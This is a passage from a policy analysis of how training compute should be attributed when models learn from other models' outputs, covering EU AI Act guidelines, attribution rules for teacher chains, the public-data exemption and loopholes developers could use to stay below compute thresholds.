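Dividing the teacher's compute among the students seems fair, and it is the only one of the three rules under which the amounts added to the students' totals sum to the compute the teacher used. But each student's share depends on how many other developers train on the dataset. The first developer to train on it has a total of 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. When a second developer trains on it, the first one's share halves and its total falls to 9.9 × 10^24, below the threshold, although its model hasn't changed. The first developer could bring this about by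 arranging for someone else to train a small model on the same data.

Nobody knows the number of users either. HyperAI's page for OpenThoughts3 showed 139 downloads in one stored copy. The Chinese version, HyperAI's *OpenThoughts3-1.2M 推理数据集*, showed 150 about a month later. If downloads were the measure, each user's share would have fallen by 7% in that month. These counts also cover only one mirror of the dataset, which is hosted on Hugging Face too. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one company may download the files twice and another may never train on them. When somebody merges the dataset into a larger one, the original publisher can't see who uses the larger one.

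A regulator could fix each share on the day training starts. The first developer would then add the full amount, the second a half, the third a third and the thousandth a thousandth. Together they would add about 7.5 times the compute actually used (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), and the first ten developers would account for 39% of that total. The shares would no longer change, but two identical students trained a year apart would have different totals.

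A compute threshold is meant to identify capable models, and a student model learns as much from an answer whether ten other students train on it or ten thousand. Dividing the compute used to generate a dataset equally among its users therefore doesn't suit the threshold's purpose. The repeated counting in the first row of the table is also less of a problem than it looks, because the regulator compares each model with the threshold separately and doesn't need to add up the totals of a thousand developers.

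The remaining options are to count the full amount of compute or none of it. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable text, and they compare generating it to creating an ordinary dataset. They concede that the EU AI Act suggests otherwise, since one of its recitals lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's answer depends on whether the data is public.

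### The exemption for public data

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but may leave it out if the data is publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

This is a good reason for text scraped from the web but a poor one for OpenThoughts3. A developer downloads that dataset by name, and its description identifies the teacher, so the developer knows what it downloaded even if an auditor can't pick out the model-written part.

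Casper and colleagues give two other reasons for exempting free, open resources. One is that records of where models and data came from are often inconsistent. Guha and colleagues' work on OpenThoughts supports this. They tested 21 sources of maths questions, and their list gives no origin for three of them, two of which contain more than a million questions each. Even a conscientious developer couldn't say which teacher model, if any, was behind such a source.

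Poor records for some datasets do not by themselves justify exempting well-documented ones. But if only documented datasets counted, developers close to the threshold would prefer datasets with no named teacher, and publishers who wanted users would have a reason to leave the name out. A blanket exemption avoids these incentives, which is probably a better argument for it than the one in the guidelines.

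The other reason is that open resources provide what Casper and colleagues call a "zero-effort capability floor". Counting them would not show which developers had gone beyond what is available to everyone. This argument is persuasive for a small dataset that thousands of people can afford to use. It is weaker near the threshold, where training a large model is expensive even if the data is free. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $13 million. A student trained at that expense on a trillion tokens from a strong teacher may be more capable than its reported compute suggests, and few members of the public could reproduce it.

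In most cases the exemption leaves out very little compute. Llama 3.1 405B would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens, with none discarded, before the generation compute alone reached 10^25 FLOP. The exemption matters for developers who are already near the threshold or who train on very large synthetic corpora, and some of them may have generated those corpora themselves.

### Publishing data in order to exempt it

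Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model. It first uses Llama 3.1 405B, running on its own chips, to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text, which takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps the text private, its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student over the EU threshold. If it uploads the text to a public site before training, it can report 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

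The wording of the European Commission's exemption allows this, since it sets no condition on who published the data or when. It also leaves "publicly accessible" undefined. A developer could put five trillion tokens, roughly 20 terabytes of text, on a slow server under an obscure name, where few people could find or download it. Rejected drafts count when the data is private, but it is unclear whether they count if the developer publishes only the drafts it kept. A strict regulator could still count them because they never became public. On a looser reading, the whole generation run would be exempt.

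A developer could also use this method with text bought from a competitor, by posting the text online and then claiming it as public data. But doing so would probably break the competitor's terms publicly, which may deter more developers than the compute rules do.

The trick requires giving the text to the developer's rivals, so a company that spent several million dollars on a corpus may prefer to notify the Commission. The guidelines are also not binding. They provide for case-by-case assessment, and their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. An official who found that a developer had uploaded its corpus the day before training could cite that rule, though the developer could reply that the exemption is explicit.

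Casper and colleagues suggest an exception to address this problem. If the developer openly released a resource shortly before it began developing the model, for example within the previous six months, regulators may want to count that resource anyway. They have in mind a company that releases a half-finished base model and then builds on it, but the exception also covers datasets. They define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so a company couldn't avoid this by having an official partner publish the data. An informal arrangement with a friendly research group would be harder to catch.

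A major practical advantage of the exception is that only the party that has the figures is asked for them. A developer that generated its own dataset knows the teacher, the number of tokens and the number of rejected drafts. It can't use poor records as an excuse, and it can tell its own text from the rest of the web.

The weak point is the date development begins. Suppose a developer releases a dataset on 1 January. The dataset counts if development of the student begins on 1 June but is exempt if development begins on 2 July, so the developer gains by dating the start as late as possible. Casper and colleagues define development to include curating data, which helps. If the developer made the dataset for this student, development had already begun when the dataset was released, so it was not a pre-existing resource. The developer can answer that the dataset was a separate project, and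 a regulator would then have to judge the developer's intentions from internal plans and emails.

A developer can also wait six months. That is a long delay for a company racing its competitors, but worked solutions to maths problems don't become outdated quickly, and a company that releases a new dataset every few months would always have an older one that qualifies. The exception also puts an honest publisher at a disadvantage. In the example above, the publisher must add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to its own student's total, while a rival can download the same text the next day and add nothing.

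It is not obvious why the duty should end after six months. The developer's records do not get worse in that time, and only the common-floor argument gets stronger, as other developers catch up by using the data. A regulator that exempts public data mainly because of poor records could drop the time limit and have developers always count text they generated themselves, published or not. That would remove the dispute over dates but make the publisher's disadvantage permanent.

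### Model-written text on the open web

Developers also train on model-written text without choosing to. People publish articles, product descriptions and forum posts that a model wrote, and the crawlers that collect web pages for training pick these up. The page may not identify the model, and the developer usually can't tell how much of its corpus models wrote.

The possible size of the omission is easy to work out. Let s be the share of a student's training tokens that models wrote. If the student reads each token once, the formulas for generation and training give:

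**Generation compute ÷ own compute = s × teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)**

If models of the same size as the student wrote 10% of the text, the generation compute is about 3% of the student's own. But if Llama 3.1 405B had written 10% of the text for the small student in the first section, generation would have taken 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly nine times the student's own compute, but only 15% of the EU threshold. A developer that scrapes the web can't measure s or the size of the teachers.

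Guha and colleagues checked whether long reasoning like QwQ's could be found on the web, which would have saved them from generating it. They trained a simple classifier to separate answers in OpenThoughts-114K from ordinary web pages, ran it on a large filtered crawl and read some of the pages that scored highest. These did not resemble a reasoning model's work. One was an answer key to an algebra textbook. But other researchers had published that crawl in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so it could hardly have contained much text of this kind. The search also provides no evidence about model-written news or advertising.

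The Commission's reason for the exemption holds here, and a second reason applies whether or not anyone can detect the text. The recital in the AI Act covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel review only wants the review, and the chatbot would have used the same compute even if no student model had ever trained on it. A dataset like OpenThoughts3 is different because its makers generated it for training, even if they didn't know whose models would use it.

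This distinction fails only if a developer plants the text, for example by spreading its synthetic corpus over thousands of ordinary-looking websites and then collecting it with its own crawler. That would be slow and expensive for trillions of tokens, and pointless under the present guidelines, since a single public upload achieves the same thing.

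## Chains of models that teach one another

The teacher model that generated a dataset may itself have been trained on another model's text. A law that counts the teacher's training compute has to specify whether to include the compute used to train the teacher's own teachers, and how far back to count.

Such chains are common. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of datasets for the later stages of training, finds that developers build most new open datasets by reworking older ones or distilling stronger models rather than starting from scratch.

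### A lineage through DeepSeek and NVIDIA

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes in unusual detail the training data of a language model with 12 billion parameters (Nano 12B for short). NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, so its own training compute is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Other organisations' models produced some of those tokens. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote and solved science questions. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, cleaned up web pages about mathematics and turned some of them into dialogues. NVIDIA then cut Nano 12B down to 9 billion parameters and used the original, itself a student of these outside models, to teach the smaller version.

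Some of Nano 12B's teachers had been students too. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from R1. R1, in turn, probably started from V3's base weights, since the two have the same size and design and R1 came out a month after V3. Epoch AI says that GPT-4o helped to produce Phi-4's synthetic data.

NVIDIA released many of the questions and answers as a public dataset, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists that dataset among its model's training data. EngGPT2 is therefore a student of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but not of Nano 12B, which only trained on some of the same text.

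| Teacher → student | What the student received | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (base) → R1 | Weights | Inferred from size, design and dates |
| R1 → V3 | Outputs | Second-hand, from Casper and colleagues |
| GPT-4o → Phi-4 | Text | Second-hand, from Epoch AI |
| R1, V3 and Qwen3 → Nano 12B | Questions and solutions | Documented in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |
| Phi-4 → Nano 12B | Cleaned pages and dialogues | Documented in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |
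| Nano 12B → Nano 9B | Weights and outputs | Documented in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |
| V3 and Qwen3 → EngGPT2 | Text, through NVIDIA's dataset | Documented in *EngGPT2* |

NVIDIA writes only "DeepSeek-V3", a name that DeepSeek has used for more than one version, so the V3 that taught Nano 12B may not be the version that learned from R1.

The table describes a graph, in which each model is a point and each arrow runs from a teacher to its student. A model's ancestors are all the points from which someone can reach it by following arrows. Two of the longest routes to Nano 9B are:

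**V3 (base) → R1 → V3 → Nano 12B → Nano 9B**

**GPT-4o → Phi-4 → Nano 12B → Nano 9B**

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) drew a similar graph for datasets. They had language models read the descriptions, papers and blog posts behind 83 popular datasets, then do the same for every source they found. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the deepest ancestry, averaging almost three links, compared with about one for general-purpose datasets. Because the graph only maps datasets, even a complete version would not give the compute of the models that generated them.

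### Six attribution rules

O(m) is model m's own compute, and G(m) is the generation compute used to produce the outputs it learned from. Their sum, W(m), is the compute spent directly on m. T(m) is the total that a regulator compares with the threshold.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Own compute only | T(m) = O(m) |
| Own plus generation compute | T(m) = O(m) + G(m) = W(m) |
| Recursive sum | T(m) = W(m) + the sum of T(t) over m's direct teachers t |
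| Each ancestor once | T(m) = W(m) + the sum of W(a) over all of m's ancestors a |
| Largest ancestor | T(m) = the largest W among m and its ancestors |
| Fixed fraction | T(m) = W(m) + f × the sum of T(t) over m's direct teachers t |

In an example with three models, A's developer trains it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. B learns from A, and its own compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. C learns from both A and B, and its own compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The arrows are A → B, A → C and B → C, the same pattern as R1, V3 and Nano 12B. The example omits generation compute to keep the sums short.

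Under the recursive sum, B's total is 5 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^26 = 2.05 × 10^26. C's total is its own 3 × 10^24 plus the totals of both its teachers, or 4.08 × 10^26. If only a tenth of each teacher's total is counted, B's total is 5 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^25 = 2.5 × 10^25. C's total is then 3 × 10^24 plus a tenth of its teachers' combined 2.25 × 10^26, or about 2.6 × 10^25.

| Rule | B's total | C's total | C against 10^25 | C against 10^26 |
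|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute only | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Own plus generation (ignored here) | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Recursive sum | 2.05 × 10^26 | 4.08 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Each ancestor once | 2.05 × 10^26 | 2.08 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Largest ancestor | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Fixed fraction of one tenth | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

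C's highest total is 136 times its lowest. Under every rule that counts A's training, C is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Of these rules, only the fixed fraction keeps C under 10^26, the threshold in the defunct US order. The fraction used here is one tenth, but any fraction between about 3% and 35% would also leave C between the two thresholds. This range does not show whether the evidence supports any particular fraction.

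Including generation compute would rarely change this table. To bring C from 3 × 10^24 to 10^25, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would have to write 35 trillion tokens. In the real lineage, Phi-4 produced 133 billion tokens of cleaned pages and 73 billion tokens of dialogue for Nano 12B. If Phi-4 read about as much as it wrote when cleaning the pages, this work took roughly 10^22 FLOP in total, less than 1% of the student's own compute.

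### Counting one training run several times

The recursive sum counts A twice because two routes lead from A to C. It counts every ancestor once per route, so the total depends on the number of routes as well as the amount of compute used. The fixed fraction has a milder form of the same fault, because it adds a tenth of A's compute to C directly and another hundredth through B.

Overlaps like this occur in real datasets. Li and colleagues found that open-instruct-v1, a collection of instructions and answers, contained one of its sources a second time inside a larger set, and measured 46% redundancy. If 46% of the entries were surplus copies and every entry took the same compute to generate, a developer who added up the generation compute source by source would report nearly twice the true amount. Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but a student's text doesn't copy its teacher's in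 this way, so nobody can find A's second route to C by comparing files.

Counting each ancestor once prevents double counting only if the regulator treats training runs, rather than models, as the ancestors. If R1 did start from V3's base weights, the own compute of both models includes the same base training run, because own compute covers any weights a model starts from. Nano 12B learned from both, so counting each model once would still include that run twice in Nano 12B's total.

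The regulator must also decide how much a model has to contribute before it counts as a teacher. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's latest large model, which trained on 5.4 million summaries of court cases written by a Qwen3 model with 22 billion active parameters. At 500 tokens each, writing the summaries took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. For another legal dataset, the same Qwen3 model only sorted paragraphs into seven categories. Either task would add an arrow to the graph. Under the recursive sum, or when each ancestor counts once, that arrow adds all of the Qwen3 model's training compute to the total. If the Qwen3 model trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 20,000 times as much as writing the summaries.

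### Missing links and uncertain figures

If a developer doesn't disclose its model's teacher, developers later in the chain can't count the compute of that teacher or of the models before it. Suppose a fourth model, D, was trained with 2 × 10^24 of its own compute and learns only from B. If B's developer has named A as B's teacher, counting each ancestor once gives D a total of 2.07 × 10^26. If it hasn't, D's developer can count only B's 5 × 10^24 and reports 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. D's developer has done nothing wrong, and it can't add a margin of error for the missing compute because it doesn't know whether B had a teacher.

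Li and colleagues treat a dataset as the start of a chain if they can find no source for it or if it predates 2020. By that test, 68% of the general-purpose datasets in their graph are starting points. Some of these are presumably original, but others may have sources that nobody recorded, and the graph doesn't show which are which.

Published information about a chain of teacher models can run out quickly, as it does for NVIDIA's Nano 12B. NVIDIA names most of the model's teachers, but it calls the one that wrote programming questions only "an LLM" and refers readers to an earlier report for details. Tracing the chain through Phi-4 soon leads to GPT-4o, a closed model whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

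A developer can also hide the start of a chain. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which its developer trains above the threshold but never puts on the market, while selling a student that stays below it. They add that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators look for models that companies use only internally. Another organisation that distils the student is even less likely than a regulator to find the hidden teacher. A teacher can also be unreleased without any plan to evade the law. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following January, so V3 presumably learned from a version of R1 that outsiders couldn't yet look up.

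Records of which models are in a chain can go back further than records of their compute. According to *EngGPT2*, anyone who distributes a model trained on NVIDIA's dataset must follow terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. This gives developers a reason to record which models wrote their data, whatever compute rules require. However, the licences contain no FLOP counts and no reference to GPT-4o, which is two steps further back on another branch.

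Where the figures do exist, estimation errors pass down the chain. Erben and colleagues note that estimates from the hardware and parameter methods can differ by up to a factor of two for the same run. If A's true figure is between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, the uncertainty about A is a hundred times C's own compute, so even a perfect measurement of C's run would barely improve the estimate of the total.

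A longer chain doesn't necessarily make the percentage error worse, because the percentage error of a sum of positive amounts can't exceed that of its least accurate part. But in a longer chain, more reports depend on each early figure. Suppose A's developer first reported 9 × 10^24 and then corrected it to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the largest-ancestor rule, every descendant that was below the threshold would cross it on the same day, even though no model had been trained further.

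The fixed fraction is more sensitive to error because it is applied again at every link. If the right fraction were 5% and the regulator chose 10%, the contribution of an ancestor three links back would be eight times its correct value.

### Loops

Two companies' models can each learn from the other. Suppose the regulator draws one point for each product name, and X and Y teach each other. The recursive sum then gives:

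**T(X) = W(X) + T(Y), and T(Y) = W(Y) + T(X)**

Putting the second equation into the first gives T(X) = W(X) + W(Y) + T(X), which no finite total can satisfy. The fixed fraction does give an answer, because each trip around the loop adds less than the one before:

**T(X) = (W(X) + f × W(Y)) ÷ (1 − f²)**

Counting each ancestor once also works, and gives W(X) + W(Y) for both models.

A better graph has a separate point for every version. X1 teaches Y1, Y1 helps to teach X2, and so on. This graph has no loops, because no model can learn from text that doesn't exist yet. The recursive sum is therefore finite, but it is still far too large. If each version uses 10^24 FLOP of its own and learns from its predecessor and the rival's latest version, the totals for X1, Y1, X2, Y2, X3 and Y3 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 × 10^24 FLOP. Y3's total is twice the EU's threshold, although the developers used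 only 6 × 10^24 FLOP on all six versions together.

The arithmetic is clearer than what a model gains from such exchanges. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) find in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that these exchanges can expose a model to concepts missing from its own training data and can also make models perform more alike on shared tasks. If later rounds mostly make models perform more alike, a compute total that grows by two-thirds with every new version badly overstates what the student learns.

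Release dates can give the wrong order for a chain of models. Li and colleagues delete any link in which the source came out after the dataset supposedly made from it, which is a sensible way to remove errors and also prevents loops. But a regulator who applied the same test to models would delete the link from R1 to V3, because DeepSeek published V3, the student, before R1, its teacher. The regulator would instead need the date on which the teacher generated the text, which usually only the developer knows. A customer who used the teacher through an API may not even know which version produced the text.

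Erben and colleagues offer a rule for one kind of loop, the generative adversarial network, in which two models train together. One model produces examples, the other learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Their rule is to count the compute for both models' training and inference. This is workable when one developer runs both models in a single process and has all the logs. It is harder to apply to rival companies, because their models learn from each other's finished versions, months apart, and each company has logs for only half of the exchange.

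### Why nearly every model would end up over the threshold

A student's total is never lower than its teacher's if we use the recursive sum, count each ancestor once, or count the largest ancestor. Once a model crosses the threshold, all its descendants therefore cross it too. If someone uses 10^18 FLOP to train a small model on a few hundred of C's answers, counting each ancestor once gives that model a total of 2.08 × 10^26. A model trained on the small model's answers inherits the same figure. The threshold would then cover any model linked to a large ancestor, and after enough generations of shared datasets, few developers could show that their models had no such link.

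A chain can also cross the threshold even if no model in it is large. If every generation uses 10^24 of its own compute and learns from the one before, the eleventh generation exceeds 10^25 when each ancestor is counted once. If each model learns from all its predecessors, the recursive sum doubles with every generation and exceeds 10^25 at the fifth.

Counting only a fixed fraction of the teacher's total stops the count from growing without limit when each model has one teacher. If every model uses the same compute of its own and the fraction is one tenth, the total never exceeds about 1.11 times one model's own compute, however long the chain gets. With several teachers, the fraction applies to each. If each model has ten teachers, the ten tenths add up to one teacher's full total, and the count again grows without limit. Ten teachers is realistic, since NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised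 ones in-house for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and distilled them all into the final model. A regulator could count the fraction of only the largest teacher's total, but this would ignore all the other teachers.

The exemption for open resources that Casper and colleagues propose would stop the count in a different way. All the outside teachors named above for Nano 12B have open weights, so NVIDIA would leave out their training compute and count only its own work, including the runs in which it used them to generate text. Leaving out Phi-4 would also leave out GPT-4o. The drawback is that a closed model's compute can go uncounted when its abilities are passed on through an open model. If open model B learned from closed model A, a developer who buys text from A may have to count A's training compute, while one who downloads B and gets A's abilities second-hand doesn't.

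### Rules for merged models and reused weights

Erben and colleagues do not propose a rule for chains of outputs. They would leave both reusable synthetic text and the training of the models that wrote it out of the count. They argue that even complete records of that training would not show how much of the compute contributed to the quality of the data. But they propose rules for developers who combine the weights of existing models, and two of these rules resemble rules in the table above.

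In merging, a developer averages or otherwise combines the parameters of several models to make one. If the models share a base, the developer counts the base's compute once and then adds the compute used only for each model. For example, if two models were each specialised with 10^24 operations from the same base, which took 8 × 10^24, the merged model's total would be 10^25. Adding the two models' full totals would count the base twice and give 1.8 × 10^25.

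When a developer averages several saved states of one training run, each later state adds only the training done since the previous one. NVIDIA averaged states this way at the end of pre-training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The model's own compute in that stage was about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The merge covered the last 500 billion tokens. If it used states saved every 25 billion tokens, as the team's routine merges did, it averaged about 20 of them. Counting each state as a separate model would wrongly give a total of roughly 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

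The study treats models built from existing weights differently, for example when a developer combines several finished models into one mixture-of-experts model. It suggests counting only the training compute of the largest part, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would give a combined model of 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. The study acknowledges that developers could "hide" FLOP this way by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but reports no evidence that they do.

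These two proposals are hard to reconcile. Ten models with no common base, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP if their developer merges them, but as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, if it makes them parts of a mixture-of-experts model. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to describe its model as a mixture of experts.

The merging rule is the more useful of the two for outputs because it supplies the missing definition of counting each ancestor once: add every training run a single time, however many models contain it. But someone who merges models has all their files and normally knows where they came from, while a student's developer has text and can't tell from it that two of the teachers share a base or that one taught the other.

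A merged model starts with the parameters that the earlier compute produced, whereas a student trained on text gets only what the prompts drew out of the teacher. Both rules ignore whether that was ten answers or ten billion. Taking the maximum makes some sense for a model that contains its largest component whole. But a small student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would get the same total, even though it contains none of the teacher's parameters and may be far less capable.

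The maximum can also be too low, and the loophole that the study mentions is easier to use with text. Joining models' weights requires compatible designs, while a developer can mix text from any number of teachers in one file. The maximum may already understate the compute behind Nano 12B, though nothing suggests that NVIDIA intended this. One of its other teachers, Qwen2.5-72B, took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, assuming the same 18 trillion tokens as for the smaller Qwen2.5 model earlier. The larger Qwen3 teacher, with 22 billion active parameters and an assumed 20 trillion tokens, took 2.6 × 10^24. Adding Nano 12B's own 1.4 × 10^24 gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold even with most of its teachers uncounted. The largest of the three runs is below the threshold.

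## What laws and official guidance count when the teacher is someone else's

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a model's cumulative training compute, but its articles don't define that term. The closest to a definition is in Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles. Under the recital, cumulative training compute includes the computation used for "the activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that wording alone, one could argue for counting an outside teacher's whole training run, since the developer uses the teacher to make the student more capable. The counterargument is that the teacher's owner carried out that run to improve the teacher, perhaps before anyone had planned the student.

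The European Commission settled most of this argument in July 2025, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

### What the EU counts

As a general rule, developers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex then deals with particular techniques:

- **Generated data:** the developer counts the forward passes that produced the data, including data it discarded, unless the data is public.
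- **Reused weights:** the developer counts the training compute behind any weights that it merges, averages or starts from.
- **Teachers:** the developer may leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".
- **Helper models:** the developer may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a student's answers during training.

Of the six attribution rules in the previous section, this is own plus generation compute, with an exception for public data.

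The guidelines don't define distillation. Epoch AI reserves the word for learning from a teacher's probabilities, but the Commission probably didn't mean it that narrowly. If it did, the exclusion would not protect a developer who trains on text from an API, and the general rule might bring the teacher's training back into the count. That would be perverse, because a student that learned from text would have far more compute attributed to it than one that learned from probabilities, which are a richer signal. For synthetic data, the Commission also asks developers to count the forward passes and doesn't mention the training of the model that performs them.

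It is less clear whether grading counts. When a competitor's model scores a student's answers, the scores are arguably synthetic data too. Even if they aren't, the general rule seems to cover the forward passes that produce them, since the scores help to improve the student. The exclusion for helper models applies only to the compute used to train them. A cautious developer would therefore count the compute for the tokens the grader read and wrote, but not the compute used to train the grader.

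Generation compute counts only towards the higher threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as the amount "directly contributing to parameter updates", and developers compare that amount with 10^23 FLOP. A student trained with 7 × 10^22 FLOP of its own compute therefore stays below 10^23, even if its teacher used another 5 × 10^22 to generate the training data. The earlier example, in which the teacher's size decided whether the student reached 10^23, would require a rule that counts generation compute towards both thresholds.

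### How accurate the estimate must be

A developer's estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If the developer knows only the lowest and highest possible totals, it can meet this requirement by reporting a suitable figure between them, as long as the highest is no more than 1.86 times the lowest (1.3 ÷ 0.7).

This means the developer could report an acceptable total without knowing much about the teacher's size, as long as generation compute lies somewhere between almost nothing and 86% of the student's own compute. For a student with 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute, the upper end is about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would have to process 3.8 trillion tokens to use that much. Even Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, under the high assumptions used earlier, come to about 3 trillion tokens.

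The 30% margin doesn't help a developer whose range includes the threshold, because an acceptable estimate may still be on the wrong side of it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. The Commission wants the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30% margin can support. Developers must also keep counting throughout the model's life, so if they improve a released model with another batch of bought text, the compute used to generate that batch goes into the total.

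### A student with two outside sources

Suppose a developer downloads company A's base model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer trains it on another 6 trillion tokens. These include 50 billion tokens of answers from company B's closed model, which the developer selected from the 500 billion it bought.

| Part | Counts towards 10^25? | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
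| Company A's training of the base model | Yes | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 |
| The developer's further training | Yes | 6 × 70 billion × 6 trillion = 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Generation of all 500 billion tokens by company B's model | Yes | 10^23 at 100 billion parameters, 10^24 at a trillion |
| Training of company B's model | No | Unknown |

The total is between 8.9 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If B's model took 10^26 FLOP to train and that counted too, the total would be about eleven times the threshold.

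A's training counts because the student contains A's parameters, while B supplied only text. The largest gap in the developer's knowledge may therefore concern the base model. If A hasn't published its training data size, the developer has to guess at about two-thirds of its own compute total.

The developer must also find out whether it is the "provider" of the new model, the company that owes the legal duties. Someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The developer used 40%, so it qualifies. If it could neither learn nor estimate A's compute, the threshold would instead be a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The developer's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times the lower threshold.

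These fixed amounts are default values, which a regulator sets for use when the true figure can't be obtained. They are used only to decide who is a provider. The guidelines give no default for a developer to use when it adds up its cumulative compute and the base model's training compute is unknown.

In a chain of models, the EU rules count compute from much further back when a developer reuses weights than when it trains on text. A developer who trains on DeepSeek-R1's answers counts at most R1's forward passes. One who starts from R1's weights counts R1's training and, if R1 started from V3's base weights, the training of that base. Read literally, the rule also covers the compute used to generate any private synthetic data those weights were trained on, because cumulative compute includes it.

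The rule for reused weights in the Commission's guidelines counts every part of a combined model, so it also avoids the loophole in Erben and colleagues' proposal to count only the largest part.

### A law firm's contrary reading

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives the opposite answer on teachers. According to this law firm's note, distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take into account the compute used to create the original. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits.)

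The official text contradicts DLA Piper's view of distillation. It expressly excludes the parent model's training, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". DLA Piper's view of quantisation is better supported, because a quantised model reuses the original's weights.

The note may also be right about the outcome for smaller versions of a company's own model. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company distils its flagship into a smaller version, the Commission might regard the two as one model and apply the flagship's duties to both, depending on how independently the company trained the smaller one. But this argument covers only work done by the provider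 or on its behalf, so it doesn't apply to an outside teacher.

The annex is the better authority, though it isn't binding either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the July text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. The Commission's FAQ still gave the same thresholds and one-third rule in April 2026. The Commission has warned that its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

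### From the consultation draft to the final text

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked for comments on an earlier version of the guidelines. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) was more explicit than the final text about developers who use another company's model or get a dataset from a third party. The AI Office acknowledged that these developers may be unable to calculate the compute used to generate the data, and may not know how many outputs were rejected. It would have accepted "reasonable estimates" if they documented their method.

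| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does generation compute count? | Yes, with reasonable estimates for outside models and third-party datasets | Yes, including discarded data, but not for public data |
| Does the teacher's training count? | Not addressed | No |
| Does the training of reused weights count? | Yes | Yes |
| How much compute suggests that a model is general-purpose? | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
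| When does someone who modifies a model become its provider? | Above a third of the relevant threshold | Above a third of the original model's compute, with fixed amounts as a fallback |

The draft gives little basis for counting teacher models used in distillation, though Casper and colleagues cite it as support. It doesn't mention distillation, and its example of activities "directly feeding into the training of the model" is synthetic data generation. It also leaves out research, prototyping and other work done before the student's large pre-training run, which is when an outside teacher is usually trained. The clause on "original models" covers only those whose parameters end up in the new model. The final text therefore settled a question the draft had left open, rather than reversing a clear rule.

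A change since the draft creates a gap for reused weights. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another developer adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second developer would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The final text dropped that rule. The modification used 31% as much compute as the original, which is below the usual test's one-third threshold, so that test doesn't make the second developer a provider. The first company's model is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could treat the case as an exception, but neither company would expect that from the compute figures.

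### The Joint Research Centre study's test

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would draw the line elsewhere. They ask two questions about any computation whose status is unclear:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts.

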